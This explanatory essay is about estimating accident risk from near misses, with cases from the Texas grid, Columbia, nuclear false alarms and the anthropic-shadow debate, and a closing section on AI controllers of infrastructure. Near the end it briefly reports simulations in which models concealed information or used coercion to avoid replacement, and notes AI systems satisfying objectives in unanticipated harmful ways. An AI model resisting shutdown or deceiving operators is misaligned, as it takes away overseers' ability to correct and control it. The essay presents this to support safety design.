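Independence needs checking separately for each kind of fault, as the flight-notice backup shows. The reset's effect on the fault also needs checking, because a reset can make the fault worse. King and colleagues found 67 sites in Texas that helped supply gas to power plants and were also enrolled in a program that paid customers to give up power in an emergency. ERCOT called on that program at 12:15 a.m. on February 15, when the grid badly needed gas. The sites had presumably joined for ordinary emergencies, in which the grid was not short of gas.

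If the cause remains, the next failure may come within hours, and the long-run rate L is far too low for the period ahead. The reset then has to work again and again. A reset that fails one time in ten has a 90% chance of getting through one failure, but over five failures in a row the chance of at least one accident is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

In Texas, the frequency was back to normal by shortly after 2 a.m., but ERCOT's reserves fell below the required minimum for about four and a half hours that day, almost two hours on February 16, and 40 minutes on February 17. During any of those periods, the sudden loss of a large plant could have started another countdown.

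## Why records of near misses mislead

Analysts can learn from a near miss only if somebody reports it and the people who read the report recognize the danger. The worst accidents might leave nobody to record them. Each of these problems can distort an estimated accident rate and needs a different correction.

### Reports depend on incentives

Most near-miss records come from people who chose to report. In the United States, a pilot who reports a near miss to the confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System gets limited immunity, which means the FAA may still take action over a broken rule but won't suspend the pilot's certificate. The FAA also runs its own database of near midair collisions, and it can use reports made there against the pilots who file them. Tamuz found that the number of reports rises and falls with incentives like these, so it is not a reliable sign of whether flying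 is getting safer.

Suppose an airline has 100 near misses in a year and its pilots report 20% of them. The airline then promises not to punish anyone who reports. The next year it has 60 near misses, and pilots report 60% of them. Recorded near misses rise from 20 to 36, an apparent increase of 80%, although the actual number fell by 40%. If the airline cracked down on rule-breaking instead, pilots might report less, and the recorded number could fall while the actual number rose.

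Definitions also affect the count. Tamuz describes a near miss over LaGuardia Airport that controllers did not report because it didn't meet the formal definition of an operational error. When two planes came too close, the FAA recorded an "operational error" if it held the controller responsible and a "pilot deviation" if it held the pilot responsible. It kept the two kinds of record in separate databases, which made it harder to find shared causes.

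Customer complaints have similar problems. In an article for Engineers Ireland, the engineer Sean Brady points out that unwanted acceleration rose from under 10% of complaints about the Toyota Camry in 2000 to almost 50% in 2009. Toyota had introduced a new accelerator system in 2001, and Brady treats the complaints as near misses that the company ignored. Some of them may have been, but a fatal crash in 2009 drew heavy publicity, which would also have prompted drivers to complain.

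One correction is to use instruments that record events whether or not anyone reports them. Since 1986 FAA computers have automatically detected planes that come too close together in airspace run by the en-route centers. Such counts are more reliable than voluntary reports, but they reveal less about why an event happened. Pilots' reports showed, for example, that skilled crews were almost losing control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even at the prescribed distance. (The warning did not reach the right officials at the FAA, which acted only after several accidents.)

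With both kinds of record, an analyst can estimate how many events each one missed. Suppose computers detect 80 events, pilots report 50, and 20 appear in both records. Pilots reported a quarter of the events that the computers detected. If they reported a quarter of all events, the total is

80 × 50 ÷ 20 = 200,

of which 90 appear in neither record. The method assumes that the two records are independent. If the most obvious events are likely to appear in both, the true total is higher.

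### Heinrich's ratio

Some safety managers estimate the number of major events directly from a count of minor ones. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at an American insurance company, wrote that for every accident that caused a major injury, there were 29 that caused minor injuries and 300 that caused none. The ratio rested on the idea that chance alone decides how badly an accident ends. If that is right, preventing minor accidents should prevent major ones in the same proportion.

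Heinrich's original files are no longer available to check, and later ratios vary widely. *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses*, an online essay about global risks, collects industrial estimates of 50 to 100, 300, 600 and 3,000 near misses per accident. The estimates vary partly because industries differ and partly because studies counted different things as near misses.

A more serious objection is that catastrophes often have different causes from everyday injuries. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. Operators had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. Measures that prevent falls and cut hands would not have fixed the gauge. An independent panel later found that BP had wrongly taken its improving rate of personal injuries as a sign that its processes were under control.

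Even among events that could lead to the same accident, a single ratio hides large differences in risk. Two of the 74 recent US reactor precursors accounted for about 65% of the risk. If the plants had prevented half of the other 72, the number of precursors would have fallen by almost half but the risk by only about 17%.

A ratio of accidents to near misses is useful if all the events follow the same path and the barriers stay the same. But it is then just a conditional accident probability, and a value from another industry cannot be used.

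### Near misses that feel like successes

People can also misread a near miss even when they know exactly what happened. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argued that managers count near misses as successes and then feel safer. In one experiment, participants rated the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, but the mission went smoothly, failed, or survived a design flaw only because of the position of the sun. Participants rated the manager about as highly when the mission survived by luck as when nothing went wrong.

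In another experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to keep driving. The forecast gave a 95% chance of a severe storm, and driving through one had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. Dillon and Tinsley told only one group that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About 75% of that group chose to drive, compared with 13% of the other. Both groups knew the chance of failure was 40%, the researchers later reported in the Harvard Business Review, so the near misses had made people more comfortable with the same risk.

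The first group's choice might be easier to defend outside the laboratory, where surviving three storms would be a reason to suspect that the true risk was lower. A rover with a 40% chance of failing in each storm would survive three storms only 22% of the time. But this can't explain the participants' choice, because they had not lowered their estimate of the risk.

*Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found a similar effect for natural hazards. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss involving a flood or a possible hurricane.

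Wording can counter the effect. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took more risk after near misses they saw as disasters that "did not occur" and more precautions after ones they saw as disasters that "almost happened." The scenarios involved a household facing a hurricane, a cruise in hurricane season and an oil rig in the path of a storm. The manager of the tank of toxic liquid could truthfully report either that the high-level switch prevented an overflow or that the tank came within ten centimeters of overflowing.

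These experiments don't show that reassurance is always a mistake. Tinsley and colleagues limited their definition to good outcomes that depended on chance, which excludes last-minute rescues. When a reset works as designed, it is reasonable to have more confidence in it, consistent with the Bayesian model in the previous section. "Almost happened" can also mislead when it describes an event that three more barriers would have stopped. A calculated conditional accident probability is better than either wording, if a model covers the event.

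### Foam strikes before Columbia

The US space shuttle's heat shield was fragile, and its designers had assumed debris would never hit it. But insulating foam kept breaking off the external fuel tank during launch. Engineers could see the strikes on film and found the damage when the shuttles came home. According to Brady, the strikes worried them at first, but they worried less after each safe landing, and eventually NASA treated the damage as a maintenance issue. Sociologists call this the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept a departure from the design because nothing bad has followed.

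On January 16, 2003, a piece of foam the size of a briefcase hit the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia about 82 seconds after launch. On February 1, hot gas entered the damaged wing during the return to Earth, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

The investigation board found that the tank had lost foam on more than 80% of the 79 flights with usable pictures. That is roughly 65 flights, and none had ended in disaster before Columbia. Even if we treat all of them as safe trials, the chance of disaster could have been as high as

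1 − 0.05^(1/65) ≈ 4.5%

per flight, at 95% confidence. The record that reassured NASA was therefore compatible with losing a shuttle about once in 22 such flights.

Most of those flights had lost only small pieces of foam, so they were weak evidence of what a large piece could do. The foam that hit Columbia came from a ramp near the front of the tank. Investigators knew of six earlier flights that had lost foam from the same place, though some were identified only after the accident. Six flights without a disaster put the upper limit on the risk from such a loss at 39%, with 95% confidence. On one of the six, in October 2002, the foam dented a ring on a booster rocket. NASA assigned engineers to study the problem but kept launching.

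Brady suggests comparing what happened with what the designers specified, and investigating any difference even if the flight ended well. The specification allowed no strikes, so every strike was a deviation, whether or not it seemed dangerous. He cites the French power company EDF, which investigates even slight anomalies at its nuclear plants and shares the findings across all of them. Investigating every deviation is expensive, since a complex machine departs from its specification all the time. Someone still has to choose which deviations to study first, and they will be tempted to put the familiar ones last because those flights landed safely.

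### Accidents that would leave no observers

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) concludes that historical records systematically underestimate the frequency of events that could destroy all observers, such as asteroid impacts and enormous volcanic eruptions. People can't find an event in their past that would have prevented them from existing, however often such events happen on planets like Earth. The paper calls this missing part of the record the anthropic shadow.

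*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007) gives a numerical example in which a giant eruption has a 50% chance of happening in some period, and intelligent life has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets, 500 have no eruption, and life survives on 50 of the other 500. Of the 550 planets that still have observers, only 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their past, so the true probability is 5.5 times the rate in the observers' records.

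With e for the chance of an eruption and s for the chance of surviving it, the share of surviving planets that had an eruption is

es ÷ (1 − e + es)

This share approaches zero as s does, whatever the value of e. If every eruption killed everyone, all surviving observers would find no eruptions in their planet's past, however dangerous the planet was. Ćirković and colleagues therefore thought that the historical record could not be used to estimate the chance of such an event.

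*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) argues that survivors have no reason to think their record understates the danger. Survivors on a dangerous planet do see fewer eruptions than they should expect, but few dangerous planets have survivors, so being alive is evidence of living on a safer one. Thomas argues that these two effects cancel exactly.

To see the cancellation, suppose that half of all planets are dangerous, with a 50% chance of an eruption in each period, and the other half are quiet, with a one-in-11 chance. Life has a one-in-ten chance of surviving each eruption. After 11 periods, the observers on one planet find that it has had exactly one eruption.

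| | Dangerous planet | Quiet planet | Which it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | Quiet, by 280 to 1 |
| Exactly one eruption, if life survives | 39% | 10% | Dangerous, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both | 0.054% | 3.9% | Quiet, by 72 to 1 |

The second row shows the anthropic shadow. Survivors on a dangerous planet would typically see one eruption in 11 periods, so that row alone is evidence of danger. But the first row is much stronger evidence for a quiet planet, and together the two rows favor the quiet planet by 72 to 1. Getting one head in 11 coin flips gives the same odds in favor of a coin that lands heads one time in 11 over a fair coin. So the observers can use their record in the ordinary way.

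Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history and would exist whatever happened here. The anthropic shadow doesn't apply to the Martian, who would use the ordinary estimate. A human with the same information about Earth has no reason to reach a different estimate, because the only extra fact the human has is "I am the human," which doesn't favor either rate of eruptions.

### Objections to the shadow, and what may survive of it

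In *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022), Toby Crisford tests the idea with a game of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. A player who plans to keep the same gun for a second round has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about one in 1,000 for a player who plans to switch. The two plans would be equally good if surviving the first round were no evidence about which gun the player had picked.

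Crisford finds that the shadow can still be defended if we assume that there are many inhabited planets and that we should reason as if we were picked at random from only those observers at the same stage of their planet's history as us. The second assumption is hard to justify, or even to define outside a simplified model. Crisford points out that Bostrom, one of the three researchers who proposed the shadow, had earlier warned against conclusions that depend heavily on which observers we count ourselves among.

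A small effect might remain under other assumptions. In the comments on Rose's (2024) *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, an online post about Thomas's paper, Lukas Finnveden gave a two-planet example in which the probability of being in the high-risk case fell from 50% to 38.5% under one rule for counting observers and to 35.7% under another. Another commenter replied that the difference between the two results came from a separate puzzle about how many people will ever live. Either way, the difference is far too small to make survival uninformative.

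Thomas's reply seems right, but it doesn't make a clean record strong evidence of safety. In *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* (2023), Jessica Taylor considers whether the Cold War had a 99% or a 10% chance of causing human extinction. If both were equally likely beforehand, our survival favors the lower figure by 90 to 1, because we would have had a 90% chance of surviving under the lower figure and a 1% chance under the higher one. But if the choice were 10% or 1%, survival would favor the lower figure by only 1.1 to 1.

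The same is true of risks that build up year by year. Dynomight, in *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, argues that 62 uneventful years should modestly lower our estimate of the yearly risk of nuclear war. If the risk were 5% a year, the chance of getting through 62 years would be 4%, so we can reasonably doubt a risk that high. At 1% a year the chance is 54%, and at 0.1% it is 94%. Like the tank's 20 clean years, the record is little help in telling these last two rates apart. Dynomight compares this to juggling chainsaws every weekend for a few months without an accident, a record too short to outweigh the obvious reasons to think juggling chainsaws is dangerous.

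### Near misses as a way around the problem

People survive near misses, so those records should contain some of the information missing from the record of catastrophes. Suppose initiating failures happen at a rate λ and each has a probability q of killing everyone. Survivors will find near misses in their past at a rate of

λ × (1 − q)

If q is 10%, they see 90% of the true rate of failures, and even if q is 50%, they see half. Their record contains no catastrophes in either case. So even someone who believes in the anthropic shadow can use near misses to get a good estimate of λ.

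Records of near misses can't provide q. Someone who believes in the anthropic shadow can't count survivals as successes for the barrier, because observers would find an unbroken run of successes whatever the value of q. The estimate has to come from tests, drills or knowledge of how the barrier works. Someone who accepts Thomas's argument can count survivals, but a few of them leave q very uncertain.

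The essay on near-miss frequencies borrows a ratio from industry of one catastrophe per 100 near misses. Assuming about one near miss a year, it concludes that a global catastrophe is likely within 50 to 100 years. A commenter applied a similar method to nuclear war, assuming that 63 years of each century would resemble the Cold War. The risk came to 63% per century with one near miss a year and a ratio of 1 to 100, and to 0.21%, or 300 times less, with one near miss a decade and a ratio of 1 to 3,000. The essay also includes a guess that only about one in ten nuclear near misses is publicly known.

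Nuclear war is a poor example of the anthropic shadow, because even the largest war in the famine estimates described earlier would leave about a billion people alive. A commenter in *Nuclear war anthropics* similarly argues that if many people would survive a nuclear war, our own survival does little to explain why we don't find one in our past. The selection effect would be strong only if nearly every nuclear war killed everyone.

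### Three false alarms

On the morning of November 9, 1979, screens at several US command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Someone had loaded a training scenario into a computer connected to the live warning system. Missile crews went on higher alert, and ten fighters took off. The president's emergency command plane also took off, though he was not aboard. Officers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defense command, contacted the satellite and radar stations directly. None had detected a missile, and within minutes the officers decided the alarm was false.

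On June 3, 1980, displays at the headquarters of the US bomber and missile forces showed two missiles launched from submarines, then 220. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing, different command posts' displays showed different attacks, and the sensors showed no missiles. The false alarm recurred three days later, and engineers traced it to a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages that reported zero missiles, and the chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos.

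The third alarm came shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, at a bunker south of Moscow, when a new Soviet satellite system reported one missile launched from the United States, then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system, so he reported a false alarm. No missiles arrived. Investigators concluded that the system had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

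| Alarm | Where the fault was | What stopped it | Could the fault mislead the check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979, training scenario | Computer at NORAD | Direct contact with sensor stations | No, the sensors were separate |
| 1980, faulty chip | Communications equipment | Direct contact with sensor stations, conflicting displays | No |
| 1983, sunlight on clouds | The satellite system itself | Petrov's judgment | Yes, he had only the satellite data to go on at first |

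The first two alarms tested much the same barrier, a check against sensors that did not depend on the failed equipment. In 1983 the sensors themselves failed, so the same check would have falsely confirmed an attack. Soviet ground radar could provide independent evidence, but only after the missiles had risen above the horizon, which would have left little time to respond. Counting the three alarms as three successes for one barrier would therefore be a mistake.

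### Luck or good checks?

None of these alarms led to a launch, so analysts can read them as narrow escapes or as proof that the checks worked. The online post *How good is humanity at coordination?* describes the same split among people who worry about global risks. Some conclude from the near misses that humans can't be trusted with nuclear weapons, while others conclude from the absence of nuclear explosions in war since 1945 that humans handle them well.

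In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared two theories of dangerous technology. According to the first, backups, training and a strong safety culture can make even a complex system very reliable. According to the second, complex systems with tightly linked parts will sometimes fail in ways nobody foresees, and backups can add to the complexity. Sagan had expected the safety record of US nuclear weapons to support the first theory but concluded that it fit the second better. His evidence included a false alarm in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, when a test tape at a radar station in New Jersey led operators to report a missile heading for Florida. In 1979, simulated data again caused a false alarm.

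In 2014 Patricia Lewis and three colleagues published *Too Close for Comfort* with the British research institute Chatham House. They reviewed 13 cases between 1962 and 2002 in which someone might have used nuclear weapons because of an error or misunderstanding. They found that individuals had several times prevented disaster by using their own judgment, sometimes against the rules. Petrov's own account supports this. He later said that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues had learned to give and obey orders. If his success depended on who was on duty, it is weak evidence of what would happen on another night.

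Critics think such accounts exaggerate the danger. In *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017), the French strategist Bruno Tertrais argued that careful leaders and sound safeguards explain the record better than luck does. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, has questioned whether Petrov alone prevented a war, because Soviet commanders would have looked for other evidence of an attack before launching. In the American cases, the alarms ended before anyone asked the president to decide on a launch. The military also fixed the faults by moving testing to a separate site after 1979 and changing the messages after 1980 so that computers could detect such errors.

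The two sides are partly counting different things. According to a US Senate report by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater (1980), the warning system generated 3,703 routine alarms from January 1979 to June 1980, and another 147 that were serious enough for officers to assess whether an attack was under way. If all 147 were fair tests of the assessment process, its failure rate was probably below 2%. If only the false attacks of November 1979 and June 3, 1980, resembled a real one closely enough to count, the rate could be as high as 78%, even though officers judged both correctly. The larger count probably includes many easy cases, like the small pieces of foam on the shuttle, so the 2% is too reassuring, but it would also be wrong to ignore 147 correct decisions.

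All three distortions affect this record. No comparable Soviet count is public, and the 1983 alarm stayed secret until after the Cold War, so a list of known cases reflects American openness more than which side had more alarms. Judgment distorts the record too. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, an article for workplace safety professionals, notes that most people take near misses for false alarms. In missile warning they really are false alarms, so they are even easier to dismiss. As for survival, *We live in the luckiest timeline*, another online post, applies the shadow argument to such crises and claims that we can learn almost nothing about the risk from having survived them.

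The survival question makes a large difference to the answer. *Nuclear war anthropics* quotes someone who would have put the chance of disaster at about 25% in many of the near misses, but who began to doubt those estimates as they added up. If each of the 13 Chatham House cases had a 25% chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of getting through all of them was

0.75¹³ ≈ 2.4%

If each near miss had a 1% chance of ending in disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster every time was 88%. Someone who thought the two figures equally likely beforehand should now favor 1% by 37 to 1, but would stay at even odds if they accepted the shadow argument in full. Thomas is probably right, and if so, the record is good evidence against the most alarming estimates.

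The record is much weaker evidence against a 5% chance of nuclear war per case. At 5%, the chance of getting through all 13 cases without one was 51%, so this outcome was only 1.7 times as likely at 1% as at 5%. Yet over 13 more cases like these, the chance of at least one nuclear war would be 12% at 1% per case and 49% at 5%.

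## Applying the methods when the controller is an AI system

Reactors, power grids and missile-warning networks change slowly, so records from one decade are still useful in the next. AI systems now help run some of the same infrastructure, and a supplier may replace an AI system's underlying model several times a year. Analysts can still use event trees, failure rates and near-miss records for such systems, but they first have to check several assumptions behind them.

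### What AI does in infrastructure today

Grid operators already use AI to monitor transmission lines, isolate faults and predict supply and demand, according to the research organization RAND. Some systems also act on their own. One kind adjusts the heating and cooling of large buildings to save electricity. Another shifts demand to cheaper hours, for instance by waiting until evening to start a washing machine. In RAND's model of a very cold week in Europe, the building controls more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%. Shifting demand hardly changed prices, but it improved reserves and reduced sharp swings.

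Other systems only give advice. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a slide presentation from a US energy laboratory, describes eGridGPT, an assistant that recommends actions to control-room staff. It combines a language model with a simulated copy of the grid.

The largest advisory system in US aviation is SMART, an $875 million planning tool that draws on 200 streams of data about weather, flight paths, traffic and staffing. *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026) explains that a team near Washington uses it to prepare recommendations. The FAA's command center passes these on to air traffic controllers, who decide whether to follow them. The FAA says that in a trial around Washington, SMART helped reroute 180 flights and saved an average of ten minutes on each.

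The FAA extended SMART to all 22 en-route centers on November 10, 2026, three days before the nationwide ground stop. Officials and the company that built SMART said the system had nothing to do with the ground stop, which began with a fault in the telecommunications network. The ground stop is therefore not evidence of how often SMART fails, and three days of nationwide use provide very little evidence of that.

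In an advisory system, the person who receives the advice is a barrier only if they have the time and knowledge to reject a bad recommendation. In October, Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked for an audit of SMART. They wrote that frontline staff apparently had little or no say in its development and received only limited training.

Trust can also weaken the barrier. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) cite studies in which people often accepted incorrect AI recommendations. They argue that with each satisfactory use, people's reliance on a system can grow faster than the evidence that it is reliable. Suppose staff at first catch 95% of dangerous recommendations, but after a year of good advice they catch only 75%. If the AI makes dangerous recommendations as often as before, five times as many now get through, because staff miss 25%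 of them instead of 5%.

The time available matters even more when the AI system has direct control. Nobody could have read and approved a recommendation during the last seconds of the Iberian blackout. A system fast enough to help in such a collapse would have to act without human approval, and its mistakes would take effect just as quickly.

### A simulated grid with more and more AI

*AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a RAND working paper by Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), simulates what might happen as AI spreads among the companies that use a power grid. It adapts a 2020 model in which generating companies choose how much power to produce and companies called load aggregators choose how much to take for their customers. Each company tries to improve its own result, and all of them lose when supply and demand don't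 match.

At every step the simulation picks one company at random to reconsider its choice. The company usually takes the best option it can see, but sometimes a worse one. The probability of choosing option a is

P(a) = e^(T × u(a)) ÷ Σ e^(T × u(a′)),

where u(a) is the payoff from that option, the sum covers all the options the company considers, and a higher T makes the best option more likely.

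Tapia and colleagues tested four advantages that AI might give a company, one at a time:

| What AI changes | How the simulation represents it |
|---|---|
| Range of options | The company considers every option, while others consider only those close to their present choice |
| Speed | The company gets more chances to reconsider |
| Communications | The company is half as likely to lose its connection |
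| Accuracy | The company has a higher T |

They ran each case 50 times, for 1,000 steps, with between one and twelve AI users of each type. Problems arose only with the wider range of options. With a few AI users, the grid's total payoff rose to about the best possible level and mostly stayed there. As the number of AI users increased, the payoff rose faster, but more runs then fell to a much worse level. In the researchers' runs of the original model, no simulation that fell to this worse level recovered.

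The formula helps explain why. Suppose each bad option is e⁻⁵ times as likely as the best one, or about 1/150 as likely. A company that considers five bad options picks one of them about 3% of the time, and a company that considers 100 picks one about 40% of the time. The wider range also includes much larger changes, which the next company may be unable to offset. When the researchers restricted AI users to options near their present choice, the slide disappeared and the grid settled at a stable level, though not quite as high as in the best runs.

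These simulations contain no actual AI. An "AI user" is a company with a longer list of options, and the same slide occurred in the original model, where every company had the full list. The result also measures economic welfare, not blackouts, because the model has no overloaded lines or cascades. Tapia and colleagues present their findings as suggestions for further research. Still, the simulations give some reason to limit how far an automated controller can move in one step, and to repeat safety tests as more companies adopt AI, since a trial with one user would have missed the problem.

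### A forecast without a method

*Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country*, published by the technology consultancy Gartner in February 2026, predicts that this will happen by 2028. The Gartner analyst Wam Voster says the cause may be "a well-intentioned engineer, a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal." One of Gartner's examples is a model that mistakes ordinary demand for instability and disconnects whole regions.

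The press release gives no probability and no method, and refers clients to another report. CybersecAsia, a trade publication, reports that critics say security vendors can easily use such predictions in their marketing, and that the forecast exaggerates the role of AI and overlooks ordinary weaknesses, such as automated accounts with too many privileges. CybersecAsia doesn't name most of these critics, and the two experts it quotes run security companies themselves.

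If "will" in Gartner's forecast means a better than even chance within two or three years, the G20's 19 member countries would each have to average at least one such shutdown every 50 to 80 years. That is not absurd, because the United States alone halted flights nationwide in 2023 and 2026 after ordinary data and network faults. But Gartner doesn't explain how large a part AI would have to play, or define a shutdown, which could mean anything from a 90-minute halt in flights to a national blackout. The forecast is therefore best treated as an opinion. Gartner's advice to test updates on a simulated copy of the system and give authorized operators an override is sensible whether or not the forecast comes true.

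### Records from a model that has been replaced

Analysts who estimate a failure rate from past events assume that the system has not changed since. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares modern AI to a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. New releases and further training can change how a model makes decisions, so its failure rate may change too.

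Suppose earlier versions of a grid controller ran for 24 months and the current version has run for one, all without giving a harmful command. If all 25 months count, the upper limit on the rate is 3 ÷ 25 = 0.12 harmful commands a month, at 95% confidence. If only the current version counts, the limit is 3 a month. An analyst who counts each old month as a quarter of a new one would get a limit of 3 ÷ (1 + 6) ≈ 0.43 a month.

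Engineers can justify giving the old record more weight by replaying those 24 months of data through the new version and comparing its commands with the old ones. But a recording can't show how the grid would have responded to a different command, so they also need a simulator. They should then run the new version alongside the old one for a while, with only the old one controlling the grid.

A version number may not be enough to identify an AI system. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that a system which stores memories can drift into unsafe behavior over many interactions, even if it passes every separate test. Two copies of the same model with different memories may fail at different rates, so each near-miss record should include the model version, the stored memory and any settings that affect the model's decisions.

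### Copies that fail together

Copies of one AI model are even more prone to common-cause failure than most identical equipment, because copies with the same settings will usually make the same mistake when they receive the same data. Valves of the same design differ more from each other because they wear differently.

Suppose 20 grid regions each have a controller that fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, two or more regions fail on the same day only about once in 5,300 days, and the other regions can usually send them power. If all 20 controllers use the same model and the same rare weather pattern makes it fail, all 20 regions fail together on one day in 1,000 and no neighbor can send power. The average number of regional failures is the same in both cases, but the worst day is far worse in the second.

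An AI system that checks another has the same weakness if they share a model or much of their training data. Engineers can measure this by, for example, giving the controller and its checker the same 10,000 difficult situations. Suppose each gets 100 wrong. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong in about one situation. If they are both wrong in 40, then β, the fraction of failures with a common cause, is about 0.4, and the checker will miss about four in ten of the controller's mistakes. The test is useful only if it includes the kinds of unusual conditions in which a real failure is likely.

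### Failure paths nobody has listed

Analysts can divide a conventional grid into lines, transformers and breakers, each with a known failure rate, but they can't divide a neural network into parts in the same way. Wisakanto and colleagues add that an AI system can find ways to satisfy its objective that its designers didn't anticipate. Those may include harmful actions that the system carries out successfully, without any part failing.

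The NRC's models missed 30% of US reactor precursors in one decade, and an equivalent figure for an AI controller would be useful. Before a trial, analysts could list every kind of harmful command they expect, then count how many of the commands that operators later reject are of a kind not on the list. If three of the first ten are not, the event tree probably leaves out a large part of the risk. Analysts could get such examples sooner by deliberately trying to make the controller fail in a simulator.

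### When the controller affects its own reset

Like severe weather, an AI controller can make failures more frequent and resets less reliable at the same time, which the simple Bayesian model doesn't allow for. An AI system that saves money by running a grid close to its limits leaves less time for a reset when something goes wrong. If it also filters the data that operators see, they may not realize they need a reset.

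Suppose, with invented numbers, that switching to manual control fails 5% of the time in ordinary conditions and 50% of the time when the grid is near its limits. If 80% of the controller's failures happen near those limits, the probability that the reset fails when needed is

0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.41,

about eight times what drills in ordinary conditions would suggest.

Restarting the AI may not remove the fault. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that a system can store a temporary error in its memory and later treat it as established knowledge. Reloading that memory after a restart would bring back the error, much as the FAA's flight-notice system reloaded its corrupt file in 2023. A safer restart would load a copy saved before the error occurred, provided someone can tell when that was.

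A more unusual possibility is that an AI system acts to prevent its own shutdown. Kasneci and Kasneci cite controlled simulations in which leading models under pressure concealed information or used coercion to avoid replacement. We can't infer from these experiments how often this would happen in a control room, but they are a good reason to make sure the off switch doesn't depend on the AI, and to hold drills while the AI is running, without warning it and under difficult conditions. A run of successful drills would then be fair evidence of how reliable the reset is.

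### Looking for unsafe commands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding ways an accident could happen without a broken part. Engineers already use it in aviation, rail and other industries. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) argues that STPA suits AI because a system can become dangerous even when every component behaves as intended.

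*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four stages of hazard analysis. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. They then map who or what controls each process and what information the controller gets back. Next, they go through every command on the map and ask how it could be unsafe. Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe command.

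Take an AI controller that can disconnect customers to save a grid. The loss is deaths from a blackout, and the hazards are a frequency or voltage outside safe limits. The map has two loops, because the AI controls the grid and the operators control the AI. Here is the third stage for a single command, "disconnect 1,000 MW":

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The AI doesn't give it | Frequency is falling and relays will soon disconnect power stations, but the AI waits |
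| The AI gives it when it does harm | Voltage is already too high, and disconnecting customers raises it further |
| The timing or order is wrong | The AI first disconnects sites that supply gas to power stations |
| It lasts too long | The AI leaves homes without heat for hours after supply has recovered |

Three of these resemble what happened or could have happened in Texas and Spain. For the second row, the analyst might find that the AI learned from past shortages, in which disconnecting customers nearly always helped, and that nobody connected the AI to the voltage readings. The operators' screen might show only frequency, so they would approve its command to disconnect customers. Because no component has failed, an event tree that starts with a broken part would miss the problem. One remedy is a separate device that blocks the command whenever the voltage is too high.

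STPA doesn't require a large team. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found several defects. Finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But STPA gives no probabilities, and its results depend on how complete the map is. Barrett and colleagues studied only a simple arrangement with one controller and left systems of several interacting AI agents for later work.

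### Estimating risk in wide bands

To decide which unsafe commands matter most, analysts still need rough probabilities. Wisakanto and colleagues adapt the nuclear industry's approach by breaking each scenario into a chain of conditional probabilities, for example

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

The assessors estimate the likelihood of each outcome in bands that differ by factors of ten or more, because a precise figure would suggest knowledge that nobody has. They also group severity into bands, which start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths. They write down the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate so others can dispute a particular step.

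For the grid controller, the chain might cover one year and look like this, with invented probabilities:

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| The AI wrongly orders a large disconnection | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Operators and safety devices fail to stop it | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| The disconnection brings down the whole grid | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| All three | 0.00005 | 0.01 |

The chance of a total blackout is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100 a year. On a grid serving 29 million people, about the population of Texas, a 12-hour blackout in mild weather would total 348 million person-hours without power. At the death rate from Spain's blackout, about 120 people would die, which falls in the band that starts at 20 deaths.

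Suppose one in ten of these blackouts happens in severe cold, lasts two weeks, and causes 4,000 to 20,000 deaths, as estimated earlier. This outcome is in the next band up, and its probability is between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year. Expected deaths from the mild-weather blackouts are at most about one a year, while those from the cold-weather blackouts could be anywhere from 0.02 to 20 a year, a factor of 1,000. The cold-weather blackouts, though less likely, probably account for most of the expected deaths.

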